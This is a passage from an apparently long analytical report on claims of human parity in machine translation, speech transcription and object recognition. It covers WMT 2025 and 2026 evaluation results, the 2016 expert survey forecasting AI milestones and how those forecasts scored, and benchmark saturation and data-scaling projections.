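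Popel, Tomkova and colleagues reported in 2020 on their system for translating English news into Czech. Raters who could see the context judged the system better than a professional agency at preserving meaning, but found the agency's Czech more fluent.

In 2021, Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators re-rate output from the best systems in WMT's 2020 campaign using the MQM protocol, marking every error in whole documents. A minor error usually added 1 point and a major one 5, so lower scores are better. For English to German, two human translations averaged 0.75 and 0.91 points per segment, and the best machine averaged 2.02. For Chinese to English, the human translations averaged 3.43 and 3.62, and the best machine 5.03. The human translations were clearly ahead, and the ranking differed substantially from the one WMT had obtained with its usual raters.

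A rater who gives only an overall score can skim a fluent translation and give it 90, but marking errors requires comparing it more closely with the source. The 2021 result was strong evidence that machines were still worse than human translators in both languages, including the one for which Toral had accepted parity a year earlier. All of these systems are now obsolete, but the experiments help explain how later campaigns were designed.

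### WMT 2025: whole documents and harder texts

The 2025 campaign addressed most of the objections to Microsoft's test. Kocmi and colleagues, who organised it, used only texts first written in the source language and showed them to raters as whole documents or long extracts. For most languages, raters followed the ESA protocol and scored each passage from 0 to 100.

The organisers also chose texts that were hard to translate. They collected news, social media threads and transcripts of online videos, and used a model that predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it. They kept the documents that the model predicted would be translated worst. For English news, they started from opinion pieces because these have a more complex style than ordinary reports. The test also included fiction, such as two chapters of an amateur English story, but there was too little of it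 to select the hardest parts. People rated the half of all this material on which the systems' translations differed most.

Professional agencies supplied human translations for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people evaluated. The table compares these with the best system's translations for each pair, starting with the pair where the machine had its largest lead.

| Language pair | Human | Best system | Raters |
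|---|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | Bilingual crowd workers |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | University linguists and students |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | Translators or linguists |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | Bilingual crowd workers |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | University linguists and students |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | Bilingual crowd workers |
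| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | University linguists and students |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | Bilingual crowd workers |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | Bilingual crowd workers |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | Bilingual crowd workers |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | Translators or linguists |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | Translators |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | Translators |

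The other two pairs were scored with MQM, where scores closer to zero are better. For Japanese to Chinese, the human translation scored −3.5 and the best system −4.4. For English to Korean, the scores were −1.9 and −2.5, and the difference was not significant.

Human translations reached the top group, whose members beat all the other entries, in six of the 15 pairs: Egyptian Arabic, Japanese, Estonian, Icelandic, Korean, and Japanese to Chinese. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best AI system, or tied for best, in 14 of all 16 pairs. It matched or beat the human translation in ten pairs and did worse in five. Gemini is a general-purpose language model, so its results bear on whether translating well requires understanding. It may have benefited from reasoning before it answered, which the organisers allowed.

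The same model could translate very well into one language and poorly into another. For Czech to German, eight systems ranked above the human translation, and Anthropic's Claude 4 scored 88.8. For English to Icelandic, no system came within nine points of the human translation, and Claude 4 scored 47.8. Different people rated the two languages, so the scores aren't on quite the same scale, but that can't explain why Claude 4 was ahead of the human translation in German and 40 points behind it in Icelandic. Icelandic has fewer than half a million speakers, so models have much less text to learn from.

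In translations into Egyptian Arabic, the problem was often that systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in print. GPT-4.1 came within 1.5 points of the human translation, but Gemini was almost 18 points behind.

The Maasai scores can't support any claim of parity. The best system scored 0.2 points higher than the human translation, but both scored below 10 out of 100, and systems often produced Swahili, an unrelated language that many Maasai people also speak, instead of Maasai. The human translation may have scored so low because it was bad or because the raters were very strict. The raters evidently disagreed about what deserved a low score, since their scores on the same texts had a correlation of only 0.17.

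### Who judged, and whose translations

Kocmi and colleagues give two reasons for caution about the human translations' poor results. Professional translators prepared them, but not necessarily with the checking and revision that a sworn translation or a published book receives. Their quality also varied, because different sponsors paid different agencies. The Russian translation received the lowest automatic score of any human translation, and human raters also ranked it low. The machine's 13-point lead in Russian may therefore be due as much to a weak human translation as to a strong system.

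"Human level" at WMT thus means the quality of ordinary work from a translation agency. That is still a higher standard than the one in the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, whose translation milestone required only the level of a fluent amateur.

The organisers' other reason is that raters may have marked down human translations because they preferred different words or a different style. This is a particular concern for Czech to German and English to Czech, since each had a single rater. The significance tests compare scores across many passages, so they can show that this rater consistently preferred Gemini, but not that other readers would.

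The type of rater also seems to matter. The human translation reached the top group in five of the six pairs rated by professional translators or a mixture of translators and linguists, but in only one of the other nine, which were rated by crowd workers or university linguists and students. This is what we would expect from Toral and colleagues' experiment. However, the languages also differ between the two sets. Human translators would probably have ranked above the systems in Icelandic and Estonian whoever judged them, because the systems had little text to learn from. Several professional translators would need to re-rate the Czech and Russian texts to separate the effect of the raters from that of the languages.

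A second look at the Serbian translations suggests what such a re-rating might find. A machine translation researcher with experience of translating went through the original ratings and found that raters had left nonexistent Serbian words unmarked and marked correct passages as errors. The researcher then re-rated 40 documents in nine versions and noted exceptionally idiomatic passages, which made up about 4.2 percent of the words in the human translation and 3.5 percent in Gemini's. The poor original ratings had exaggerated Gemini's lead over the human translation, but Gemini still had the lower error rate and the better score. The human translation moved up from sixth place in the official ranking to roughly the level of the second- and third-best systems.

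Professionals often disagree about which of two translations is better. For *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), Tencent's researchers had ten professional annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English. On average, an individual annotator agreed with the experts' settled choice between two translations only 54.7 percent of the time.

Such noise can hide real differences in quality. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) examined a sample from WMT's 2024 campaign on which the official ratings could not distinguish seven of the eight entries from one another. Other rating methods ranked the same translations inconsistently, although the machines made fewer accuracy errors than the human translator. A tie in a test like this is weak evidence of parity. The 2025 results are stronger because the machines' leads were significant in most of the nine pairs despite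 the noise.

Context now makes less difference to ratings than it did in 2018. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared ratings of separate segments with ratings of whole documents, and both ranked the ten entries in nearly the same order. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the human translation shared the top group when raters saw whole documents. Context may matter less because current systems keep names and pronouns consistent, or because modern segments are often paragraphs, which already contain much of the context that Microsoft's raters lacked. Raters who see a whole document may also still judge it one passage at a time, in which case document-level tests would miss some of the errors they are supposed to catch.

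### WMT 2026 and newer models

WMT met again in Budapest in October 2026, with 23 language pairs. Raters scored several translations of the same text side by side. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the human evaluation covered 48 systems and produced 561,481 marked errors, 49 percent of them major. The organisers had planned to have people rate nearly all the entries, including weak ones that earlier campaigns would have dropped, so the 49 percent figure doesn't describe the best systems.

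The 2026 campaign was less suited to testing parity. In their plans, the organisers encouraged translators to start from machine output and correct it, and expected many language pairs to have no human translation at all (WMT, 2026). According to the instructions for WMT's 2026 evaluation task, the available references were either corrected machine output or machine translations that software had selected and reviewed. If a corrected translation beats the best system, it shows that people can still improve on machine output, but not that they would do better than the system when translating on their own.

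*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used an AI judge to rank the 2026 entries. Machine translations corrected by people ranked first on average, while translations people wrote from scratch ranked in the middle. The ranking may reflect real improvements from correcting already good translations, or a bias in the judge towards text that resembles machine output. Only human ratings can show which explanation is right.

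*Hy-MT3* gives scores for models released in the second half of 2026. Tencent's researchers had two AI models compare each translation with a reference and grade it from 0 to 100. The table shows the average grades for some leading models, all of which reasoned before answering, and for a conventional translation service. The first two columns use FLORES-200, a public test set of translated sentences.

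| System | English and major languages | English and 64 other languages | WMT 2026 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 96.8 | 96.6 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.2 | 95.9 | 91.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 | 89.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 89.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.6 | 94.1 | 87.1 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 | 66.5 |

The language models' lead over Microsoft Translator is probably real, because the best AI judges ranked systems in much the same order as human raters on eight language pairs from WMT 2026. The differences among the language models are less reliable. One of the two judges was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself and the other was an older Qwen model, so the first two rows may reflect a bias toward familiar output. That can't be the whole explanation, because a separate judge built on an OpenAI model also put Qwen and DeepSeek slightly ahead on the WMT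 texts.

The leading models scored only slightly lower on the 64 other languages, which include Icelandic and Estonian, so the gap that human raters found in 2025 may have narrowed considerably. But the group also includes Swedish, Greek and other languages with plenty of text online, so the average could be high even if results in the smallest languages are poor. The models may also have trained on FLORES-200, which has been public since 2022.

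The judges also become less consistent for languages with less training text. The two scoring methods gave GPT-6.1 Sol 95 and 92 for translations between English and the major languages, but 92 and 72 for translations between Mandarin and five other languages of China, including Tibetan and Uyghur. The second pair of scores could mean near-perfect translation or serious problems, and it is hard to know which without human ratings.

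None of these grades can establish parity, because the judges compared each translation with a reference and may have marked down translations that were better than the reference.

### Languages and texts for which parity holds

The strongest evidence of parity is for English to Chinese and English to Korean. In both, the raters included professional translators, the texts were hard, and the best system did at least as well as a translation agency. The evidence is also good for Serbian, where the second rating confirmed the machine's lead. For Czech, Ukrainian and Russian, and for Czech to German, machines were ahead by several points in 2025, but professional translators still need to confirm those results.

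Parity probably also holds for translation into English from languages with a lot of text, including the Chinese news in Microsoft's claim. Models are trained on more English than any other language, so they should write it at least as well as Czech or Korean. This is an inference, because neither the 2025 nor the 2026 campaign tested translation into English.

In 2025, human translators were still ahead for Japanese, Estonian and Icelandic, and for Japanese to Chinese. The leads in Japanese and Estonian were only three or four points, and the models in that test are now more than a year old, so the best systems may have caught up. That is less certain for Icelandic, where the gap was ten points. The smallest languages often have no trustworthy measurement of either human or machine translation quality. The 2026 campaign added Northern Sámi, Ligurian and Ladin, but Tencent's comparison of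 newer models left out all three.

Bhojpuri, an Indian language with tens of millions of speakers but little published text, is a partial exception to the pattern. Gemini beat the human translation by 2.3 points, and the raters agreed closely. In the same campaign, the AI-written Maasai was largely unusable, so low-resource languages vary too much for a general verdict.

The kind of text also matters. In 2025 the best systems scored lowest on speech, probably because they mostly worked from automatic transcripts with mistakes. For Estonian, the best system scored 71.0 on speech and 96.8 on fiction. Text in pictures causes a similar problem. When Tencent's researchers gave translation models text that other software had read from images, GPT-6.1 Sol scored only 52 out of 100, since it could not see the picture to correct misread words. A human translator would normally have the recording or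 the picture, so parity on clean text doesn't imply parity on these jobs.

Systems also make errors on ordinary text. An AI judge found at least one mistranslation in 32 percent of the outputs of Tencent's own best model on 5,000 samples from real use. Specialised tests at WMT 2025 found that leading systems had trouble with unusual spelling, technical terms and grammatical gender in some languages. The benchmark by Zouhar and colleagues that includes the sentence about the two male nurses has 3,456 examples in 109 languages. These deliberately difficult examples can't show how often a typical user will meet an error, but they show that a system can match an agency's average score and still make mistakes that a competent translator would avoid.

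Fiction had the highest scores in 2025, but this is poor evidence that machines can replace literary translators. The organisers had not selected the hardest passages, and they point out that scoring translations by marking their errors may favour one that is correct but loses the author's voice. The human translation came from an agency working on an amateur story for a test, a much lower standard than a published literary translation.

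## The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers and how its forecasts turned out

A few months before Microsoft claimed parity on telephone speech, 352 machine learning researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. Four of the milestones closely match the tasks discussed so far, and the median forecast dates for all four had passed by late 2026. Machines have met the milestones for transcription and ordinary translation, at roughly the forecast time. The other two are hard to judge because of how the survey defined them.

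### The four questions

Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 21 percent replied. They asked a random subset of the respondents about each milestone, so each milestone received between 24 and 52 answers.

Respondents estimated when each task would become "feasible", meaning that a leading laboratory "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". The table gives the standard for each task, the number of people who answered and the median forecast.

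| Task | Standard | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Speech "with a variety of accents in a noisy environment", transcribed "as well as a typical human can" | 33 | 7.8 years (early 2024) |
| Translation | "About as good as a human who is fluent in both languages" but has no skill as a translator, on most kinds of text and in most popular languages, Czech, Chinese and Arabic among them | 42 | 8 years (mid-2024) |
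| One-shot object recognition | After "only one labeled image of a new object", recognising it in real scenes as well as a typical person | 32 | 9.4 years (late 2025) |
| Translation learned from subtitles | Translating speech in a new language after learning it only from "unlimited films with subtitles", with ordinary training data for other languages | 38 | 10 years (mid-2026) |

The survey's standards for transcription and translation are lower than those in Microsoft's parity claims. A typical person transcribes less accurately than the professionals Microsoft hired, and an untrained bilingual usually translates worse than an agency. The paper's abstract obscures this by stating that researchers expected AI to "outperform humans" at translating languages by 2024, when the respondents had forecast only that it would do about as well as an amateur.

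The samples are also small. If 33 people's answers are sorted by date, the median for the whole field could plausibly lie anywhere between the 11th and the 23rd.

### How framing and averaging change the dates

Grace and colleagues asked for every date in two ways. Some respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities framing). Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing). Someone with consistent beliefs would give matching answers to both, but the two groups disagreed. The fixed-probabilities group gave a median of 10 years until AI would have an even chance of composing a top-40 song, while the fixed-years group put the chance within 10 years at 27.5 percent.

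The framing of a question can change forecasts a lot. A 2023 survey used the same two framings to ask researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers gave this an even chance of happening within 17 years under one framing and within 34 under the other. Asking about fixed numbers of years usually produces later dates, though not for every task, and nobody knows which framing is more accurate. Grace and colleagues gave both equal weight.

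They then had to combine the answers. They fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, showing how the probability rose over time, and averaged the curves:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

Here F₁(t) is the probability respondent 1 gives to the task being feasible within t years, and n is the number of respondents. The published median is the time at which the average, F(t), reaches 50 percent.

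The best-known attempt to score the forecasts, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023), lists 7 years for translation and 10 for transcription, where Grace and colleagues have 8 and 7.8. The figures differ because Levermore used only the fixed-probabilities group and took the median answer instead of averaging curves.

Leaving out the fixed-years group may explain the one-year difference for translation. It can't explain the difference for transcription, because Levermore found that the fixed-years answers on that task were even later, so including them should have pushed the median beyond 10 years. The averaging of curves is the likelier cause there. Suppose three researchers see an even chance of success after 3, 10 and 10 years, so that the median answer is 10. If the first gives a 90 percent chance of success by year 8 and the others give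 35 percent each, the average for year 8 is 53 percent, and the combined median is below 8 years.

The choice of method can matter even more than this, so a figure such as "7.8 years" is much less precise than it looks. Grace and colleagues' method gives a median of 8.8 years, or early 2025, for AI to beat professional game testers at all Atari games. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) combined the 2016 answers by taking the median of the numbers that describe each person's curve, and got late 2033.

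### Scoring the forecasts in February 2023

Levermore, who worked at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, published his scoring on the Effective Altruism Forum. He checked which tasks AI developers had publicly achieved by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. He compared the results with the forecasts for 5.5 years, because a laboratory could take a year to carry out a task once it became feasible.

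He judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, and estimated that the respondents had expected about 9. He counted transcription as met, but not translation, one-shot recognition or translation learned from subtitles. He also counted as met an easier vision task, sorting pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes after training on different classes.

To measure accuracy he used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who says 50 percent every time scores 0.25. The respondents had given dates only for probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent, so Levermore rounded down to the last of these they had reached by 5.5 years, with 10 percent as the minimum. His table of forecasts and verdicts gives these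 contributions:

| Forecast for 5.5 years | Outcome | Tasks | Added by each task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Met | 6 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 4.86 |
| 10% | Not met | 18 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 50% | Either | 7 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | Met | 1 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.01 |

The sum is 6.80, and dividing it by 32 gives 0.21. More than 70 percent of the sum comes from six tasks that AI accomplished despite a forecast probability of 10 percent for each. Transcription is one of them, and most of the others involve answering questions, explaining things or writing code.

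A score of 0.21 is better than 0.25, but not impressive. Someone who put 28 percent on every task, which also amounts to nine expected successes, would have scored 0.22. The researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first, since randomly swapping their forecasts among the tasks would raise the score to 0.27 on average. But they underestimated progress on language and overestimated it on games and robotics, which cancelled most of that advantage.

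### How much one verdict matters

Levermore's verdicts on transcription and translation were both open to dispute. One commenter planned to count transcription as unmet, citing Beaver's article on speech recognition, but had misremembered the question as requiring the accuracy of the best human transcribers. The commenter accepted Levermore's verdict after he pointed out that the question's wording was "a typical human". Another commenter tried Whisper on a noisy recording with several accents, thought the result was worse than a typical person's, and would also have counted transcription as unmet.

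Both sides had weak evidence on translation, and nobody had compared human and AI translations in a blind test. The first commenter counted the translation milestone as met after a few quick tests of ChatGPT. Levermore asked three bilingual friends, one of whom had taken a university course in translation, and all three thought they translated web pages better than AI did.

Transcription and translation each had a forecast of 10 percent, so each adds 0.81 to the total if AI met it and 0.01 if not. Changing one verdict therefore moves the average by 0.80 / 32 = 0.025. Counting transcription as a failure improves the researchers' score from 0.21 to 0.19, while counting translation as a success worsens it from 0.21 to 0.24.

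Levermore also calculated that the researchers would have scored 0.24 if they had expected every task to take 1.2 times less time, and 0.25 if they had expected 1.2 times more. He concluded that they had been fairly accurate about the speed of progress. However, the gap of 0.03 between the real forecasts and the slightly faster set is hardly bigger than the effect of a single verdict.

The disputes over transcription and translation don't affect that gap. In the faster set, transcription reaches an even chance after 8.3 years and translation after 5.8, both later than 5.5 years. The rounded forecast for each remains 10 percent, so changing a verdict would move both scores equally.

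Counting one task differently would nearly close the gap between the two scores. The researchers gave AI an even chance of beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds after 4 years and a 90 percent chance after 6. At 5.5 years, the real forecast rounds to 50 percent and the faster one to 90 percent. Levermore counted the task as unmet, which adds 0.81 to the faster set's total. If he had counted it as met, the faster set's score would be about 0.215, almost the same as the real one. He thought AI had probably not beaten the best players because no laboratory had seriously tried, but the researchers had been asked whether a laboratory could do it.

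Rounding adds another distortion. Translation had a 10 percent chance after 3 years and a 50 percent chance after 7, so linear interpolation gives 35 percent at 5.5 years. With that forecast, changing the verdict on translation would move the average by only 0.009. Interpolating for all 32 tasks leaves the overall score at about 0.22.

Judges also differed widely on how many milestones had been met. Zhang and colleagues considered only two of the 2016 milestones achieved by January 2022: winning at poker and beating the human benchmark on Atari games. Thirteen months later, Levermore counted ten, not including Atari. The release of Whisper and ChatGPT in between explains part of the difference, but the disagreement about Atari was purely a matter of judgement.

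### The four forecasts in late 2026

AI has met the milestone for transcription, at least in English. In the listening experiments of 2024 to 2026, the best recognisers matched or beat ordinary listeners in noise, including on foreign accents, although Whisper did worse than people in echoing rooms. The survey question doesn't specify a language or whether several people may talk at once, so a strict judge could still decide that the milestone hasn't been met. On an ordinary reading of the question, the median forecast of early 2024 was about right, and the later experiments support Levermore's verdict.

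AI had also met the translation milestone by 2025 at the latest, a year or so after the median forecast. The milestone requires only the level of an untrained bilingual, and at WMT 2025 the best systems outscored professional agencies when translating from English into Czech and Chinese, and came close in Egyptian Arabic. AI could have reached the milestone sooner, because evaluators usually compared systems with professionals, not amateurs.

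One-shot recognition is harder to settle. The question allows a system to train only on pictures of *other* objects before it sees its single example, and current models have almost certainly trained on pictures of platypuses, the example Grace and colleagues used. A laboratory could remove every picture of some animal from the training data, then compare the model with people at recognizing that animal from a single example. A model might well pass, given how well models handle unusual photographs, but the large tests of object recognition described earlier don't show that one would.

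The forecast for translation learned from subtitles is the hardest of the four to check. The question sets no standard of quality, so a rough translation might count. It is also unclear which languages the films' speech and subtitles would be in. If both are in the new language, the subtitles show only how the speech is written, and the system would have to work out its meaning from the pictures and from other languages. If the speech is in a familiar language, the subtitles supply translations, but the system gets no audio of the new language. Developers have little reason to try either version, because they can usually find other data. Whisper's training on audio with transcripts from the web suggests that subtitles are useful material, but OpenAI did not train it on subtitles alone for any language.

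AI has met two of the four milestones, and the other two remain undecided. Each had an even chance of arriving by its median date, so two successes out of four is unremarkable. If the events were independent, all four would arrive by their median dates by luck one time in sixteen.

### The surveys of 2019, 2022 and 2023

Later surveys asked many of the same questions. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences and used the forecasts of 296 of them. Each respondent gave dates for only three milestones, so each milestone received an average of 36.5 forecasts, too few to detect a change of a year or two in the forecast for a single task.

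The 2019 survey also used a different criterion: when someone would have achieved a task and made the result public, rather than when the task would be feasible. This is easier to check but should produce later dates, because a laboratory also has to want to do the task. Even so, respondents in 2019 gave earlier dates than those in 2016 for 13 of the 18 milestones in both surveys.

The next two surveys were again about feasibility. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 738 researchers in the summer of 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. In 2023 each task received around 250 estimates, about seven times as many as in 2016. The combined forecast gave all but six of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. None of the four tasks considered here was among the six.

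Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that 15 had moved later. Zhang and colleagues had found that forecasts moved earlier between 2016 and 2019. Researchers may have become more pessimistic after 2019, but the two comparisons don't establish this because they used different criteria and ways of combining answers.

Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, forecasts moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11. The table shows the change for the four tasks among people who were asked the fixed-probabilities questions. The averages leave out the most extreme answers.

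| Task | Change in average forecast | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 2.7 years sooner | 1.1 to 4.4 years sooner |
| Translation learned from subtitles | 2.7 years sooner | 0.8 to 4.6 years sooner |
| Translation | 2.7 years sooner | 2.3 years later to 7.6 years sooner |
| One-shot object recognition | 1.2 years sooner | 2.3 years later to 4.7 years sooner |

Only the changes for transcription and for translation learned from subtitles were statistically significant. The average forecast for transcription fell by 2.7 years. Since nobody could give a negative number of years, the average in summer 2022 must have been at least 2.7 years, which put transcription in 2025 or later. OpenAI released its speech recognition model Whisper that September, a few weeks after the survey closed.

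### Why researchers dated achieved tasks to the future

The organisers kept all the 2016 tasks in the later surveys, even those that AI had arguably achieved. The clearest example is poker, where a program called Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019. Zhang and colleagues dropped the poker question from their survey for that reason. But the average forecast for winning the World Series of Poker fell by a year between 2022 and 2023, so respondents in 2022 must have thought, on average, that it was at least a year away.

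The commenter who had questioned Levermore's verdict on transcription took the 2022 answers to show that researchers couldn't tell what AI had already done, and concluded that the 2016 group had probably scored well by luck. The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't follow directly from those answers. Most of the respondents were different people, and someone can be badly informed about poker programs and still have a good sense of how fast speech recognition is improving.

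The survey method is part of the explanation. The organisers assigned tasks at random, so a specialist in computer vision might have to estimate dates for poker or translation tasks. The questions also asked how long a task would take, which suggests that nobody had done it yet. The curves the organisers fitted to the answers start from zero probability on the day of the survey, so the combined date always lies in the future, though it would have been very close if nearly everyone had answered "now".

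Respondents may also have interpreted the tasks more strictly than Levermore did. A researcher who had heard a recogniser fail on a Scottish caller or a crowded meeting could reasonably say in 2023 that machines did not yet match a typical human across "a variety of accents". The 2021 survey of speech researchers supports this explanation. Its respondents were specialists and could answer with a year in the past, but at least half of them put parity in transcription in 2030 or later.

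## The three tasks compared: years taken and data required

Microsoft claimed human parity in object recognition five years after the first ImageNet challenge, in machine translation 12 years after the first WMT campaign with human raters, and in speech transcription 25 years after the Switchboard calls were recorded. By this count object recognition was the quickest and transcription the slowest, but the order depends on the starting date and the standard for human level.

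| Task | Start of the standard benchmark | First parity claim | Years | Result on stricter tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | 2010 (ImageNet challenge) | 2015 | 5 | Level with trained people on the original photographs by 2020, behind them on new ones |
| Translation | 2006 (WMT) | 2018 | 12 | Ahead of translation agencies in nine of 15 language pairs in 2025 |
| Transcription | 1990–91 (Switchboard) | 2016 | 25 | Ahead of paid transcribers on calls between strangers by 2022; no such result for family calls |

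### Other starting dates

Each starting date in the table is open to argument. *Switchboard-1 Release 2* (Godfrey and Holliman, 1993) reports that Texas Instruments recorded about 2,400 Switchboard calls in 1990 and 1991. Other laboratories did not receive the recordings until 1992 and 1993, and in 2000 NIST first used the test set behind Microsoft's speech recognition claim. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) describes the 2006 WMT campaign, which covered translation between English and French, German or Spanish. WMT did not add Chinese, the language of Microsoft's translation claim, until 2017.

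We could instead count from the year of the test set used for each claim, or from a well-known early project in each field: Bell Labs' recogniser of spoken digits (1952), the Georgetown-IBM demonstration (1954) and MIT's Summer Vision Project (1966).

| Years to the first parity claim, counted from | Object recognition | Translation | Transcription |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standard benchmark | 5 | 12 | 25 |
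| The test set behind the claim | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| An early project | 49 | 64 | 64 |

Translation was the fastest task if we count from the test set, but tied for slowest if we count from an early project. The early projects are the better guide to how long researchers needed, because counting from a benchmark mostly measures how late somebody built it. For example, the ImageNet challenge began two years before AlexNet, after more than four decades of slow progress in computer vision. However, the longer translation figure includes about twenty years in which the American government funded very little of this work.

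### Stricter standards

Microsoft's 2016 system only matched ordinary professional transcribers on Switchboard, but a later IBM system did clearly better than the people it was compared with. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022), a linguist corrected the reference transcripts, and commercial services produced new transcripts of the same calls. On the corrected test, the IBM system, built by Tüske and colleagues, had a word error rate of 2.3 percent, compared with 4.3 and 4.8 percent for the two best human services. The linguist could consult the human transcripts but no machine output while making corrections, so any bias probably favoured the humans.

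The IBM system had other advantages. Most of the test speakers also appeared in its training data, its developers had tuned it on the test set, and it received recordings already cut into utterances. Cutting the recordings lowered the error rates of five other recognisers by up to 1.3 percentage points. If it helped the IBM system that much, the system's error rate on uncut calls would be about 3.6 percent, still lower than either human service's. The effect of the other two advantages is unknown.

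Commercial recognisers were closer to the human services in accuracy. Microsoft's had an error rate of 4.5 percent and cost about 3 cents a minute, while the two best human services charged $1.25 and $2.75. However, much of the human error came from leaving words out. At least 97 percent of the words people wrote were right, compared with 93 to 96 percent for the commercial recognisers. A reader who cared more about wrong words than missing ones would still have preferred the human transcripts in 2022.

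By the stricter tests in the first table, object recognition took ten years from the start of its benchmark to reach human level, translation took 19 and transcription about 31, which is the same order as before. But no result shows that machines have reached human level on the newer set of ImageNet photographs or matched IBM's careful transcribers on family calls. By those standards, translation would be the only one of the three tasks at human level, and only for some languages.

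### How quickly later benchmarks reached human scores

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, compared several benchmarks and found that machines once needed decades to pass the human score but now routinely did it within a few years. To put different benchmarks on one scale, they set the best score at a benchmark's launch to −1 and the human score to 0:

scaled score = (score − human score) / |starting score − human score|

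For example, the winner of the 2010 ImageNet challenge scored 71.8 percent on top-5 accuracy, and the human annotator Andrej Karpathy scored 94.9 percent. AlexNet's 83.6 percent in 2012 is about halfway between them, so its scaled score is −0.49.

Models reached human scores fastest on collections of language tests. When researchers introduced GLUE in 2018, they thought that solving it was "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods", but models passed the human score within a year. Models passed the human score on SuperGLUE, its harder successor, even sooner, according to Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023).

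These times exaggerate how much progress has sped up. A new benchmark is first tested with the best models of its day, so the starting score on one from 2018 already reflects all earlier progress, while the Switchboard calls are older than almost every method later used on them. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) lists the 12 benchmarks in the updated comparison, which include Switchboard and ImageNet but no translation test, perhaps because translation has no fixed human score to put at zero.

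Passing the human score is also different from saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its scores can no longer separate the best models, whether or not those models match people. By this definition, 29 of the 60 text benchmarks in the study were saturated. Older benchmarks were saturated more often than newer ones, and keeping the test questions private made little difference to whether a benchmark was saturated.

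The count of 29 depends on a debatable choice. If the best model answers 90 percent of 10,000 questions correctly and the fifth-best 88 percent, the usual standard error of that gap is 0.44 points, so the models clearly differ. Akhtar and colleagues treat the test as if it had only 100 questions, the square root of 10,000, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. This raises the standard error to 4.4 points and puts the benchmark in their "high" band of saturation. When they counted every question instead, more than four in five benchmarks moved to a different band, though their ranking hardly changed. The finding that saturation increases with age is therefore more reliable than the count of 29.

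### Forecasting from learning curves

A learning curve shows how a system's error changes with the amount of training data. If the curve has a regular shape, developers can measure the first part and calculate how much more data they would need to reach a lower error.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured learning curves for all three tasks at the Chinese company Baidu. They trained networks on a small sample of each dataset, roughly doubled the sample again and again, and searched for the best size of network at each step. With very little data the networks could only guess. On ImageNet this lasted until they had about 25 photographs per category. After that, error fell as a power of the amount of data:

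error = α × m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, α is a constant, and β is a negative number that sets how steeply the error falls. If we write the formula once for the current error and once for the target, and divide one by the other, α cancels out. What remains gives the factor by which the data must grow:

data growth = (current error / target error)^(1/|β|)

Some theories predict a β of −0.5, which means that halving the error takes four times the data. The measured curves were flatter, so halving the error takes even more data. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) uses these curves to project how much data each task would need to reach an ambitious target.

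| Task | Error at the time | Target | β | Data growth by the formula | Data growth in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 28% of word pieces | 12% | −0.128 | 750 times | 750 times |
| Object recognition | 19.4% (top-1) | 5% | −0.309 | 80 times | 81 times |
| Transcription | 9.5% of characters | 4% | −0.291 | 20 times | 33 times |

For translation, the error has to fall by a factor of 28/12, or 2.33. Raising that to the power of 1/0.128, or 7.81, gives about 750. For object recognition, the error has to fall by a larger factor, 3.88, but the power is only 3.24, which gives about 80. The paper's figure of 81 differs only because of rounding.

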